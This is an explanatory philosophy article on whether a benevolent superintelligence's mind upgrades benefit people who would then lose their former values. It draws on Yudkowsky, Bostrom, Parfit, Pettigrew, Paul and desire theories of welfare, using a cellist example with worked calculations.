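# Should a superintelligence upgrade people if they then lose their former values? Self-modification, hedonium and human welfare after a good singularity

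## What does it mean to upgrade a person who then loses their values?

In writing about advanced artificial intelligence, an upgrade is a deliberate change to a person's mind meant to improve it, for instance by giving her a better memory or a steadier mood. An upgrade could work as planned and still leave her no longer caring about the things she used to live for. She may be content, even grateful, though her earlier self might have refused in horror had she seen the result. Philosophers disagree about whether such a change benefits her, and some doubt that she would still be the same person afterward.

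Today's drugs and implants change minds only a little, so the question is usually asked about superintelligence. In the late 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. Usage has changed little since. An Asia Times article about the October 2025 public statement against building such systems describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Here, the term means a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including neurosurgery and persuasion.

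A singularity is a rapid transition to superintelligence, usually thought to happen because each improved system helps to design the next one. In a good singularity, the people who live through it end up safe, free and materially rich. This is a large assumption, but it lets us consider the change of values on its own. In such a world, nobody takes an upgrade to keep a job or escape an illness, and nobody sells one that does not work, so those reasons to distrust upgrades no longer apply.

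Much of the present debate goes back to *Singularity Fun Theory*, a web page of 25 January 2002 on which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) asked whether people with endless lives and full control of their own minds would run out of things worth doing. Such worries were already familiar to transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human limits. Two years later he proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. In essays of 2007 to 2009 he argued that people want more than happiness, and he expanded the page into a series on fun theory, his name for the study of what would make a very long and very free life worth living. *Fun Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, explains that critics such as George Orwell had remarked that authors could not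 imagine a Utopia where anyone would want to live, and that people may not work towards a future nobody can imagine wanting. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt mainly with what happens if AI goes wrong. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposed that AI goes well, so that human effort serves no practical purpose and human nature becomes malleable.

### A cellist and three offers

Take a cellist who has built her life around her music, her daughter and her faith. A superintelligence that wishes her well makes her three offers, and she is free to turn all of them down.

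Offer A makes her far more intelligent, but the system honestly tells her that she will probably lose interest in music and in her faith afterwards. Yudkowsky described a plausible mechanism for the loss of interest in music, which is that a cleverer mind generalises better and so finds fewer things new. A human who has solved the ordinary Rubik's Cube may find a four-dimensional version a fresh challenge, whereas a much smarter being sees the same problem again and gets bored. He expected the gain to exceed the loss, because each step up in intelligence seems to open a larger space of new problems than the one it closes, as the step from ape to human did, though he admitted that he had no mathematical proof of this. Even if he is right, this is more consoling for someone who wants interesting problems than for someone who wants to go on playing Bach.

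Offer B permanently raises her mood and is meant to leave everything else about her unchanged. She would still play the same pieces, say the same prayers and pick up her daughter from school, but she would feel better while doing these things.

Offer C replaces the cellist's ambitions with ones she would always achieve. She now wants to play the Bach suites as she hears them in her head, and she never quite manages it. Yudkowsky's page mentions a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who alters himself to enjoy carving table legs for a very long time. After Offer C, the cellist would want something like that and get it every day.

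Taken to its limit, Offer B would turn the cellist into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible and nothing else. Her memories, her technique and her attention to a child all take up brain tissue that could be producing pleasure instead. Someone who cared only about her mood could remove these one at a time, making room for a little more pleasure each time, until nothing of her remained except the pleasure. Some philosophers think this would be the best possible use of matter. Yudkowsky was already hostile to the first steps in this direction in 2002. He thought that switching on the pleasure of food without any experience of eating was the "least enlightened" way to keep enjoying food after leaving the body behind.

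### Ends and means

Distinguishing terminal values from instrumental ones helps show what the offers alter. A terminal value is something a person cares about for its own sake, while an instrumental value is a means to something else. Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone whose sister has pneumonia. "I want to save my sister" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" use the same verb, but the person would immediately stop wanting to give her penicillin if it turned out to be poison.

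The essay then makes the distinction exact with a simple model of choice. An agent has a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is, and a set of beliefs P, which give the probability of each outcome after each action. The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over all outcomes o, of utility times probability:

EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a)

Let U, which represents the agent's terminal values, be 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. If she lives with probability 0.9 on penicillin and 0.3 without it, those are also the expected utilities of giving and withholding it, so the agent gives it. Penicillin doesn't appear in U, so its value comes entirely from the agent's beliefs, P, and changes if they change.

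A terminal value need not be absolute. The essay considers someone who would let the sister die if saving her caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. That person still values the sister for her own sake, but values the Earth more. Similarly, the cellist can love music for itself and still miss a concert when her daughter is in hospital.

### Three routes to new values

**New knowledge** changes P but not U. Suppose the cellist learns that her practice routine is damaging her left hand, and she drops it after twenty years. She does so for the sake of the same music, though an observer might say that her values had changed. Bostrom (2012) writes in *The Superintelligent Will* that any intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it gets new information, but has reason to protect its final goals.

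The old values also provide a measure of how much the new knowledge was worth. Suppose a test could reveal in advance whether penicillin will work for the sister. In nine cases out of ten it will, and she lives. In the tenth, the doctor withholds it, and if her chance without it is still 0.3, her overall chance rises from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. The test was worth 0.03 on the agent's original scale. In models of this kind, as Bostrom notes, information never has negative value, though the result assumes that the agent does not care about knowing or not knowing for its own sake and that others cannot read the agent's mind.

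**Greater ability** can change U as a side effect, as in Offer A. The loss isn't logically necessary. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a genius could be devoted to the cello and to God. But the thesis is about which minds could exist, and the cellist needs to know what a given procedure will do to her brain. Bostrom also warns that enhancement could corrupt a person's goals, depending on how it is done.

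The warning has some basis in neuroscience, because the brain's functioning depends on the relative sizes of its parts. People with Williams syndrome, who lack a stretch of chromosome 7, struggle with arithmetic and shapes, and as children they show little fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributes some of this to a frontal cortex that keeps its size while regions behind it shrink, so that frontal signals, including social emotions, have an unusually strong influence. If he is right, a surgeon who enlarged one region might change what a patient cares about without altering anything recognizable as a value. This is a hypothesis about a disorder, so it is only a loose guide to enhancement.

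*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a survey on LessWrong, rates the risk of distorted values much higher for brain emulation (scanning a brain and running it as software) than for genetic or surgical methods. According to the survey, the structures beneath the cortex carry much of what a person values and are also more varied in their physiology, so they would take more work to model accurately. Engineers would be tempted to fill the gaps with anything that made the emulation run, even if it was inaccurate.

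It seems hard to raise intelligence without also affecting values. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a companion essay on the dangers, tries to treat intelligence separately. It discusses gains of 30 or 50 IQ points and excludes kindness, emotional tone and conscientiousness from what it means by intelligence. But it includes empathy and taste, and it allows that the method used might affect a person's interests or values. A musician whose taste changes is close to caring about different music, so the essay's definition doesn't seem to separate intelligence from values in the cellist's case.

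**Direct rewriting** changes U on purpose. Offer C does this, and so, less obviously, does part of Yudkowsky's early answer to boredom. He proposed attaching human emotional drives to ever-new kinds of problems, so that a person might one day feel about puzzles as she now feels about food. He conceded that such a drive would be arbitrary from a sufficiently abstract point of view, but replied that the human craving for fat is arbitrary too.

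Offer B is hard to classify. If it does exactly what it promises, U doesn't change. But her low mood is sometimes useful to her. When she is unhappy with a phrase, she goes back and practises it, and a cellist who is pleased with every take may gradually stop caring how it sounds. In that case, B is another offer that changes her values as a side effect.

### Why a change of ends is harder

If only the cellist's beliefs change, her earlier and later selves can agree on whether she gained, but if U changes, they may have no shared standard for judging. Suppose she now rates a life of music and prayer at 10 and a life of pure mathematics at 3, and that after Offer A she would rate them at 2 and 9. The upgrade is a loss of 7 points on her present scale and a gain of 7 on her later one. More evidence will not settle the disagreement, because both selves may accept all the same facts. Adding the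 scores together does not help either, because numbers from two different utility functions have no common unit.

It doesn't follow that she should refuse. Bostrom argues that an agent normally has reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later, but he points out that people often do the opposite. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Perhaps they already want to become someone who loves in that way, or they want the life of a parent and accept the change of heart as part of it. In either case, their old values give them a reason to acquire new ones. The cellist may well have had her daughter this way, and few people would say she chose badly.

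It can also be hard to tell which route a person has taken. The cellist's faith rests partly on beliefs about what exists. If a sharper mind leads her to conclude that there is no God, she may have learned a fact and kept her deepest wish, to serve whatever is most worthy of service, though it now needs a new object. Or the devotion may itself have been the terminal value, and she has lost it. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* notes that people have no list of their ends and can work them out only through error-prone investigation. So even afterwards, the cellist may be unable to say whether Offer A corrected her beliefs or replaced what she cared about.

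### Three theories of what is good for her

Whether an offer benefits her depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three kinds, a division Derek Parfit made standard in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself for a person, and only pain is bad in itself. On desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. On objective list theory, several things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants them.

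| | Offer A (intelligence) | Offer B (mood) | Offer C (easy ambitions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good if the new life is more pleasant | Good | Good if success keeps feeling good |
| Desire theory | Old desires fail, new ones may succeed | Good if she wants to feel better | Excellent at face value |
| Objective list theory | More knowledge, less art and worship | Some gain while the rest stays intact | Bad |

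Hedonists think a cellist who gives up playing loses only the pleasure it gave her, and that anything equally enjoyable makes up for it. Many people think a lifetime's devotion is worth more than that. Hedonists can still give a clear answer on Offer A once someone can predict how the new life will feel.

According to desire theory, whether a person gets what she desires depends on how the world turns out, whatever she feels about it. If the cellist wants her daughter to flourish and the daughter does, the desire is satisfied even if the mother never hears of it. She also wants to be playing at seventy. Under Offer A she will not be, and by then she will not mind. The bare theory does not settle whether the abandoned desire still counts against the upgrade. Offer C is a harder case for the theory, because a woman who wants only to carve table legs, and carves them, has all her desires met.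 Desire theorists commonly reply that only informed desires count, meaning those a person would keep if she knew all the relevant facts. But the carver may know every fact about her own history and about music and still want to carve table legs, so this reply seems too weak by itself.

An objective list theorist can say that the guaranteed successes in Offer C are a poor sort of achievement, which other theorists struggle to say. On Offer A, the same theorist has to weigh understanding against art, and perhaps against worship, which only some lists include, and the theory gives no rule for weighing them. Some list theorists would also object to Offer B if it kept her cheerful through her daughter's funeral, because they would say she had lost part of what it is to love a child.

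Even a hedonist may not approve of Offer B at its limit, where the cellist turns into hedonium. Hedonism as a theory of welfare is about what is good *for someone*, and on that theory more pleasure is better for the cellist. But once she has become hedonium, it is hard to say whose welfare has increased, or whether she has benefited at all. Anyone who still recommends the conversion must also assume that pleasure makes the world better no matter who has it or whether anyone recognisable is left.

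## By whose values should an upgrade be judged, the old self's or the new one's?

The cellist has to decide about Offer A before it happens, so it seems natural for her to judge it by the values she has now. Writers on AI have a well-known argument for this, which Yudkowsky illustrates with Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can see that he would kill some of them if he took it. Knowing that he would be pleased with the result afterwards doesn't tempt him.

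The expected-utility formula shows why Gandhi would refuse the pill. Let his utility function U be minus the number of people he kills. If taking the pill would lead to ten murders and refusing it to none, taking it has an expected utility of −10 and refusing it has 0. The pill would also give him a new utility function, U′, on which ten murders might score +10. But he doesn't use U′ to judge the outcomes, because he is choosing with the goals he has now. U′ matters to him only because having it would make him more likely to kill.

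Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and expects it of almost any sufficiently intelligent agent, whatever its goals. For a program that can copy itself at will, he thinks preserving its goals may matter more than the survival of any particular copy. He allows exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others inspect it, so that they will trust it in a bargain. It might change its goals because others care what they are, or delete a part of its utility function that takes more storage than its likely usefulness justifies. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Even then, the agent uses its present goals to decide whether to make the change.

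### Why Gandhi's refusal proves less than it seems to

Bostrom aimed to predict what AI systems would do, and he explicitly set aside whether their behaviour would be prudent or moral. His argument applies equally to a murderer who is offered a pill that would make him gentle. The murderer wants people dead and sees that his gentle self would spare them, so he refuses. Hardly anyone thinks he should refuse. Gandhi's refusal seems right because his values are good, but the argument about goal preservation would support keeping any values, as long as they came first.

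The argument also assumes an agent whose goals are complete and settled. *What might superintelligences value?*, an Oxford University Press blog essay, describes unwillingness to change one's desires as a popular requirement of rationality in debates about superintelligence. It links the debate to David Hume, who thought that reason serves the passions, so learning about the world may show someone how to get what she wants but shouldn't change what she wants. Kantians, according to the essay, think that some things are worth wanting and that more knowledge should lead rational beings to want them. If the cellist suspects that such things exist and that she isn't yet clever enough to see them, she has a reason to be curious about Offer A, whereas Gandhi has no comparable reason to be curious about murder.

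She may also dislike some of her own values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines a man called Giang who values seriousness in everything and thinks that joking with friends is a waste of time. But Giang would like to care slightly less about seriousness and slightly more about fun. He is sure that spending more time with his friend Gail, who strikes the right balance, would make him more like her. Bostrom's model can accommodate Giang by giving him a goal about his own goals, but it then no longer predicts that he will resist the change. The model's predictions about real people depend on which goals are listed for them, and most people could not list their own.

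### Tying the hands of a later self

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* contains a human counterpart to Gandhi. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought she might well feel that she was bound by her promise to the young man and that the older one could not release her from it.

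Many readers side with the young man, but this may be because they like his ideals. Suppose he had been a fanatical defender of serfdom, had signed the estates over to a league for restoring it, and had become a liberal at fifty. Few people would want his wife to hold him to the document. Pettigrew gives a milder modern example in which neither side is clearly better. Fernando's pension scheme lets him irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do this now, but he knows that in retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children.

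Judging choices strictly by present values also gives odd results in ordinary life. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Erik, can pay £50 now to visit a theme park full of terrifying rides when he is ninety. He would enjoy the trip enormously today but probably won't at ninety, so it would surely be a mistake to buy the ticket because he values excitement now.

The opposite rule, that the later self decides, is no better. Pettigrew also describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months would remove that risk. She also knows that if she conceives now, she will come to love that particular child and will not wish for a different one. She will therefore be glad she didn't wait, but this seems a very poor reason not to wait. The cellist's gratitude after Offer A might be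 similar. It would be sincere, but it would come from the change she was trying to assess.

Sometimes the later self will regret either choice. Suppose Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so far that her own book will fall short of them, and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, by which the book would have been good, and wish she had written it. She therefore can't follow the rule of doing only what she will later be glad of.

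### Choosing what one cannot imagine

All these people know roughly what they are choosing between. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks readers to imagine a one-time chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. They would gain immortality, speed and strength, but would live as undead monsters. Their friends and relatives have all become vampires already and say it is wonderful.

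Paul calls such an experience transformative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two kinds of change. The change is epistemic if it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. A human can't imagine being a vampire well enough to put a number on how good it would be. The change is personal if it alters her core preferences and the way she lives. This makes the friends' advice suspect, because they now have vampires' preferences.

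Paul concludes that people cannot choose rationally in such cases by the usual method of imagining each outcome and comparing them. According to Bykvist's (2015) review of *Transformative Experience*, she thinks the choice can still be rational if the person values discovering what the new life is like, whether it turns out to be good or bad. Bykvist finds this surprising, because it seems that someone could rationally decline to become a vampire without considering the value of discovery. For example, a person who thinks it wrong to keep animals for their blood can refuse without knowing how the blood tastes. The cellist might likewise refuse Offer A because it would end her life of worship, without knowing what it is like to be a genius.

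In *Transformative Choices*, Chang doubts that cases like Paul's raise any difficulty for the standard approach. In these cases, an event after the choice transforms the person, whereas she is more interested in choices that themselves change who someone is. Offer A belongs with Paul's cases, since the operation, not her signature on the form, would change the cellist. If Chang is right, accepting it is a gamble with unfamiliar outcomes, like those people take whenever they emigrate.

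A superintelligence might make the upgrade much less of a gamble by forecasting very accurately how content the cellist would be afterwards and what she would say about it. She still could not imagine the new life from the inside, but most people can't say exactly what a medicine will feel like either, and they rely on good statistics. Even a complete forecast of her later preferences would not settle the other half of Paul's problem, which is whether those preferences or her present ones should have priority. Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), the page for an interview with Paul, raises this question for someone who is confident they will love being a vampire.

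### Growing into a value

In Paul's examples people change in a single step, but Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people mostly acquire their deepest values by working towards them over years, and that they can do this rationally. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class. The student doesn't yet enjoy symphonies for their own sake, so she may reward herself with chocolate for listening to the end. But if she only wanted chocolate, she could buy some without taking the class. She takes it because she dimly senses that music has a value she can't yet appreciate, and she wants to become someone who can.

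Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value she does not yet fully grasp. Part of such a reason appeals to her as she is now, such as the chocolate or the wish to seem cultivated, and part points to the value as she will later understand it. She knows that her present reasons are inadequate and expects better ones to replace them. On this account, the old self is not the judge, because she admits that she can't yet see the value clearly, but the new self does not simply take over, because the old one has to work to become her.

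If the cellist has long felt that she is missing something in mathematics, she could aspire to Offer A in this way, perhaps taking it in small steps and studying between them. If mathematics has never meant anything to her, a single operation that makes her love it looks more like something that happens to her. Callard's account is attractive because it describes how people do come to love music or their work. It is less useful for telling good aspirations from bad ones. A recruit to a cult may also sense something valuable that she can't yet grasp and put up with the boring parts, and in the end her new reasons may seem much better to her than the old ones.

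### Giving both selves a say

Pettigrew looks for a compromise. He treats a person as a group of selves at different times and asks how the group should decide. He proposes using the person's present beliefs about what will happen, but a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves.

Suppose that the old cellist rates staying as she is at 10 and upgrading at 2, and that the new one would rate staying at 3 and upgrading at 12. Ignore past selves, and let w be the weight on the old self, so that 1 − w is the weight on the new one. If both selves rate both lives, the scores are:

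staying = 10w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 7w

upgrading = 2w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 10w

Upgrading and staying score equally when 17w = 9, so staying scores higher once the old self's weight, w, exceeds 9/17, or about 0.53. With equal weights, upgrading scores 7 and staying 6.5. If the old self has a weight of 0.6, staying scores 7.2 and upgrading 6.

Pettigrew offers a geometrical defence of averaging. Each self's ratings can be plotted as a point on a graph, with staying on one axis and upgrading on the other. The old self is the point (10, 2), the new self is (3, 12), and the weighted averages form the straight line between them. For any compromise off this line, some point on the line is nearer to both selves. Pettigrew thinks that a compromise should not be further from anyone's ratings than it has to be, so it should be an average. This argument doesn't help to choose w, since moving along the line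 brings the compromise closer to one self and further from the other.

The calculation above also differs from Pettigrew's method, which counts only the selves who exist in the outcome being rated. If the cellist stays as she is, the new self never exists, so her rating of 3 is left out and staying scores 10. Upgrading still scores 12 − 10w, because the old self exists before the operation. Upgrading now wins only if w is below 0.2. With equal weights, staying wins by 10 to 7, which reverses the earlier result. Pettigrew's method seems fairer, because someone who will never exist can hardly complain of being ignored, but it makes the case for upgrading much weaker.

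### Do the two selves share a scale?

The averages are meaningful only if a point on the old self's scale is worth the same as a point on the new one's. Pettigrew accepts that two utility functions don't automatically share a unit, and compares ignoring this to averaging Celsius temperatures with Fahrenheit ones.

The difficulty comes from the way in which utilities are measured. Call the worst outcome the cellist can think of 0 and the best 20. If she is indifferent between staying as she is for certain and a gamble with an even chance of the best and the worst, then staying is worth 10. But the numbers 0 and 20 were arbitrary. Any other pair, with the larger for the best outcome, would represent her preferences equally well. So one can halve all the new self's ratings, or add 5 to each, without changing anything about what she prefers. The verdict, however, may change:

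| New self's ratings of staying and upgrading | Upgrade if w is below (both selves rate both lives) | Upgrade if w is below (only existing selves count) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 12 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 and 6 (halved) | 0.36 | Never |
| 8 and 17 (5 added) | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Halving the ratings changes the unit, which affects both methods. Adding 5 moves the zero point. This makes no difference when the same two selves rate both lives, because each life gains the same amount, but on Pettigrew's method it raises the score for upgrading but not for staying. He therefore needs to fix both the unit and the zero point.

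A simple way to do this is to score everyone's worst outcome as 0 and everyone's best as 1. Pettigrew rejects this rule, using the example of Michael, who keeps thinking up more horrible things that could happen. Each new horror becomes Michael's 0 and raises the scores of everything else, so he seems to value a lemon ice cream more than before. Offer A would make the problem acute, because a far more intelligent cellist could presumably imagine much better and much worse outcomes than she can now. The rule would then squeeze her ordinary joys and disappointments into a narrow range of scores, even if she cared about them as much as ever.

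The economist John Harsanyi proposed comparing people's welfare by imagining being each of them. The cellist would ask whether she would rather be herself now, playing Bach, or her later self, proving theorems. If Paul is right, she can't imagine being her later self well enough to answer.

Pettigrew's own solution is to match intervals, comparing a change in how much someone values a thing with the gap between two things on her old scale. Suppose that the old cellist rated her professional life at 10, playing as an amateur at 3, the upgraded life at 2 and never playing again at 0. After the upgrade, she judges that the upgraded life has risen in her estimation by the old gap between her professional life and never playing again. That gap was 10 points, so the upgraded life is now at 12. She also judges that her professional life has fallen by the old gap between it and playing as an amateur.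 That gap was 7 points, so her professional life is now at 3. These two comparisons are enough to fix both the unit and the zero of her new scale.

People do make such comparisons, and Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to expect them to. But the upgraded cellist is best placed to make this one, and she doesn't exist when the decision has to be made. A superintelligence might predict what she would say, but the upgrade might dull her memory of how much music mattered, so that she sincerely gives the wrong answer. The method may work tolerably well after small changes, such as a new job, but it is much harder to trust after the large ones for which the cellist would most need it.

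Even with a perfect common scale, there is a further weakness, because someone who can design the new self can also decide how enthusiastic she will be. If the new cellist would rate her life at 1,000 instead of 12, upgrading scores 1,000 − 998w and beats staying unless the old self has a weight above about 0.992. A sufficiently delighted new self can outweigh the old one unless the old self has all the weight, and Offer C is a way of producing such a new self.

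### Is it good for someone to want what she can easily get?

In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a pill much like Offer C. In his example, he is happily married, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove these attachments and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Since these are easy to get, his desires over his whole life would be better satisfied than if he had refused. If the good life is simply the one with the most satisfied desire, he should take the pill.

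John Rawls had already objected to this way of thinking in *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, a 1982 essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*. If satisfaction is all that counts, Rawls argued, people must be ready to give up any conviction or loyalty whenever a different one promises more of it. He called people who live like this bare persons. They may have a spouse and a religion, but they would leave either for one that promised more satisfaction. Yet people do sometimes give up a loyalty for a happier life, and this can be sensible, as when someone leaves a political party that has taken up all their evenings. Rawls's point is strongest against someone who would trade *any* attachment for slightly more satisfaction.

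A second criticism concerns how the new desires come about. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has shifted to fit what is available. Elster objected that the shift happens without the fox's awareness. He thought autonomy was compatible with character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as the Stoics recommended. So his criticism doesn't obviously apply if the cellist accepts Offer C knowing how it will change her desires, but it would fully apply if a system adjusted her ambitions for her benefit without telling her.

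Martha Nussbaum is more concerned with what people end up lacking. *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes poor women in India who had apparently felt no anger about being malnourished, or who had accepted all their lives that men earned more for the same work. Their contentment did not show that they had enough, so Nussbaum thinks governments should make sure that everyone has certain central capabilities, such as being able to live in good health. The drawback is that an outsider must sometimes overrule what a person says about her own life. Nussbaum reduces this problem by asking only that people have the opportunity, which they may decline to use. Offer C might meet that standard if the table-leg carver could take up the cello again whenever she liked. But she will never want to, so the opportunity may be worth little to her.

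Donald Bruckner defends such preferences in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009). A cellist who loses a finger and comes to love conducting has adapted her preferences to what she can still do, and it would be cruel to tell her that her success as a conductor doesn't count. Bruckner's test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. This works well for the conductor, but Offer C could easily include the endorsement. As Voorhoeve points out in discussing Arneson's earlier theory of welfare, people can also change their preferences about which preferences it is good to have. If the carver approves of her love of carving because the upgrade made her approve, her approval is not an independent check.

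An objective list theorist thinks little of the carver's achievements, and so has to tell a contented woman that her life is going badly by a standard that means nothing to her. The same theorist might have to tell the old cellist that she would be better off giving up her faith for mathematics, if knowledge is on the list and worship isn't. Someone who relies on the list to protect the cellist from Offer C may then have to endorse Offer A against her will.

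### Could a new satisfied desire be worth nothing?

Brian Barry suggested in 1989 that desire theorists can answer Rawls without a list, by favouring the satisfaction of desires people already have and staying neutral about giving them new desires that will be satisfied. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls this the reactive view, because a person benefits only when something satisfies desires she already has in some sense. On the rival, proactive view, she also benefits from acquiring new desires that will be satisfied.

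Some odd examples support the reactive view. Parfit imagined injecting a woman with a drug whose only effect is that she wakes each morning with a strong desire for more of it, which she can satisfy at once. On the proactive view, this improves her life by giving her thousands of satisfied desires. In Christoph Fehige's example, someone paints the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. It is hard to believe that this benefits Kate. Dietz also cites Connie Rosati's idea that what is good for a person must suit her. Hypnosis or brain surgery may make her care about something quite different, but only by changing her to fit it.

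The reactive view does not dispose of Offer C as easily as one might hope. Give the cellist three equally strong desires, to play Bach as she hears it, to see her daughter flourish and to pray every day. The first goes unsatisfied and the other two are satisfied. Offer C replaces the first with a desire to carve table legs, which she then does daily. A proactive theorist can score each satisfied desire +1 and each frustrated one −1. A reactive theorist can score satisfied desires 0 and frustrated ones −1, which is roughly how Fehige proceeds. The totals also depend on whether the ambition she gave up still counts as frustrated:

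| Scoring | Without Offer C | With Offer C, old ambition dropped from the count | With Offer C, old ambition still frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied +1, frustrated −1 | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| Satisfied 0, frustrated −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

So even if the carving adds nothing, Offer C still helps her by removing a frustrated ambition, unless that ambition continues to count after she has lost it. The reactive theorist must claim that it does in order to reject Offer C, but this claim has awkward results. For example, the cellist may have longed to be a train driver as a child, and if abandoned desires still count, her life has been slightly worse ever since because she didn't become one.

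*Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) addresses a related difficulty for desire theory, which seems to give people no reason to prefer satisfying a desire they have to swapping it for an equally strong one that will be satisfied. The example in *Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World* is Faith, who wants to be an astronaut. She can become one, or she can take a pill that replaces this desire with a desire to be a pilot, and then become a pilot. If both lives go equally well, adding up her welfare gives her as much reason to take the pill as to go into space. Yu points to desires that such stories leave out. Faith may well want not to have her ambitions exchanged, and the pill would frustrate that desire. Many people do seem to have such a desire, but the answer then depends on whether a person has it, and a cellist worn out by ambition may have the opposite one.

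Reactive theorists also have to explain why satisfying a new desire seems good for someone once she has it. Dietz imagines someone whom a hypnotist has made to want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, giving her the book now seems to benefit her. Likewise, once the cellist has become a carver, it would be unkind to take away her chisels. Fehige's scoring can explain this, because taking them away would frustrate a desire. But it also gives a long life in which every desire is satisfied a score of 0, the same as a life that never began, and a single disappointment would make that long life worse than never having lived.

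Dietz's examples of ordinary growth are even harder to dismiss. Introducing a friend to a hobby she will come to love seems to benefit her. A newborn baby or a carefree teenager may have no significant desires about the distant future, yet it would be terrible for either to die, largely because of what they would have come to want and get. If new satisfied desires add nothing, it is hard to say what they would lose by dying.

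The cellist's own childhood is a case of this sort. Suppose that at six she wanted sweets and a rabbit, and her father took her to cello lessons, which she disliked. If we judge only by the desires she had then, he did her no favour by giving her music to love, and a rabbit might have been better for her. Anyone who wants to approve of the lessons and still reject Offer C will probably have to say that it matters how her values change. The child learned to hear what was good in the music, whereas Offer C would make her love carving whether or not she had found anything good in it.

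## Is someone with new values still the same person?

Nearly everyone would say that the girl who wanted a rabbit is the same person as the woman who now plays Bach. Pettigrew's method assumes the same of the cellist before and after Offer A. But if the woman who wakes up after the operation is someone else, the cellist has died and left her flat, her instrument and her daughter to a more intelligent stranger, rather than made a bargain with her later self.

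People use "the same person" in two senses. When friends say that a man back from a war isn't the same person, they mean that his character has changed. He is still the man who left, and so still the owner of his bank account. Philosophers call this second sense numerical identity. Offer A would clearly change the cellist's character. Philosophers disagree about whether it could also end her existence, and about whether enough of her would remain for her to care what happened next.

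### Counting the links between two selves

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* gives the best-known account of identity in terms of psychological continuity. A later self has a direct connection to an earlier one if, for example, she remembers something the earlier self did, carries out her intention or still has one of her desires. Parfit calls two selves strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct connections as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A woman of seventy may remember nothing about being six, but she is strongly connected to herself yesterday, who was strongly connected to herself the day before, and so on back to childhood. On this account she is the same person as the child if such a chain joins them, the chain has the right kind of cause, and nobody else has an equal claim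 to be that child.

Some invented numbers show what this implies for Offer A. Suppose that the cellist has 10,000 connections, that an ordinary night preserves practically all of them, and that the full upgrade would leave 3,700. If a surgeon does everything in one night, the woman who wakes up has far fewer than half, so the chain breaks and the cellist no longer exists. Now suppose that the surgeon takes a thousand nights, and that each night removes a thousandth of the connections that remain. Every morning she keeps 99.9% of her links to the evening before. The share of the original links left at the end is

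0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

This is the same 3,700 as before, but now the chain is unbroken and the definition counts her as the cellist.

It seems odd that her survival should depend on the surgeon's timetable when both timetables produce the same woman. Parfit could accept this, because he thought that what matters in survival is being connected and continuous with some future person, rather than being identical to them. Connectedness comes in degrees, and he thought that someone might reasonably care less about a future self with whom she will have few direct connections. If so, a cellist who dreads losing the 6,300 links has nearly as much to dread from the slow version, which preserves the chain over a thousand nights but still leaves her without her music.

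The figure of 3,700 may also be much too low. Offer A leaves the cellist her memories, her languages and her love for her daughter, so by a plain count, four-fifths of her connections might survive even the overnight operation. But a plain count gives her faith no more weight than her memory of a bus timetable. Parfit would give more weight to connections that are distinctive of a person, so her music would count for more than her English. He didn't offer a scale of weights, so it is easy to choose weights that give the answer one wanted.

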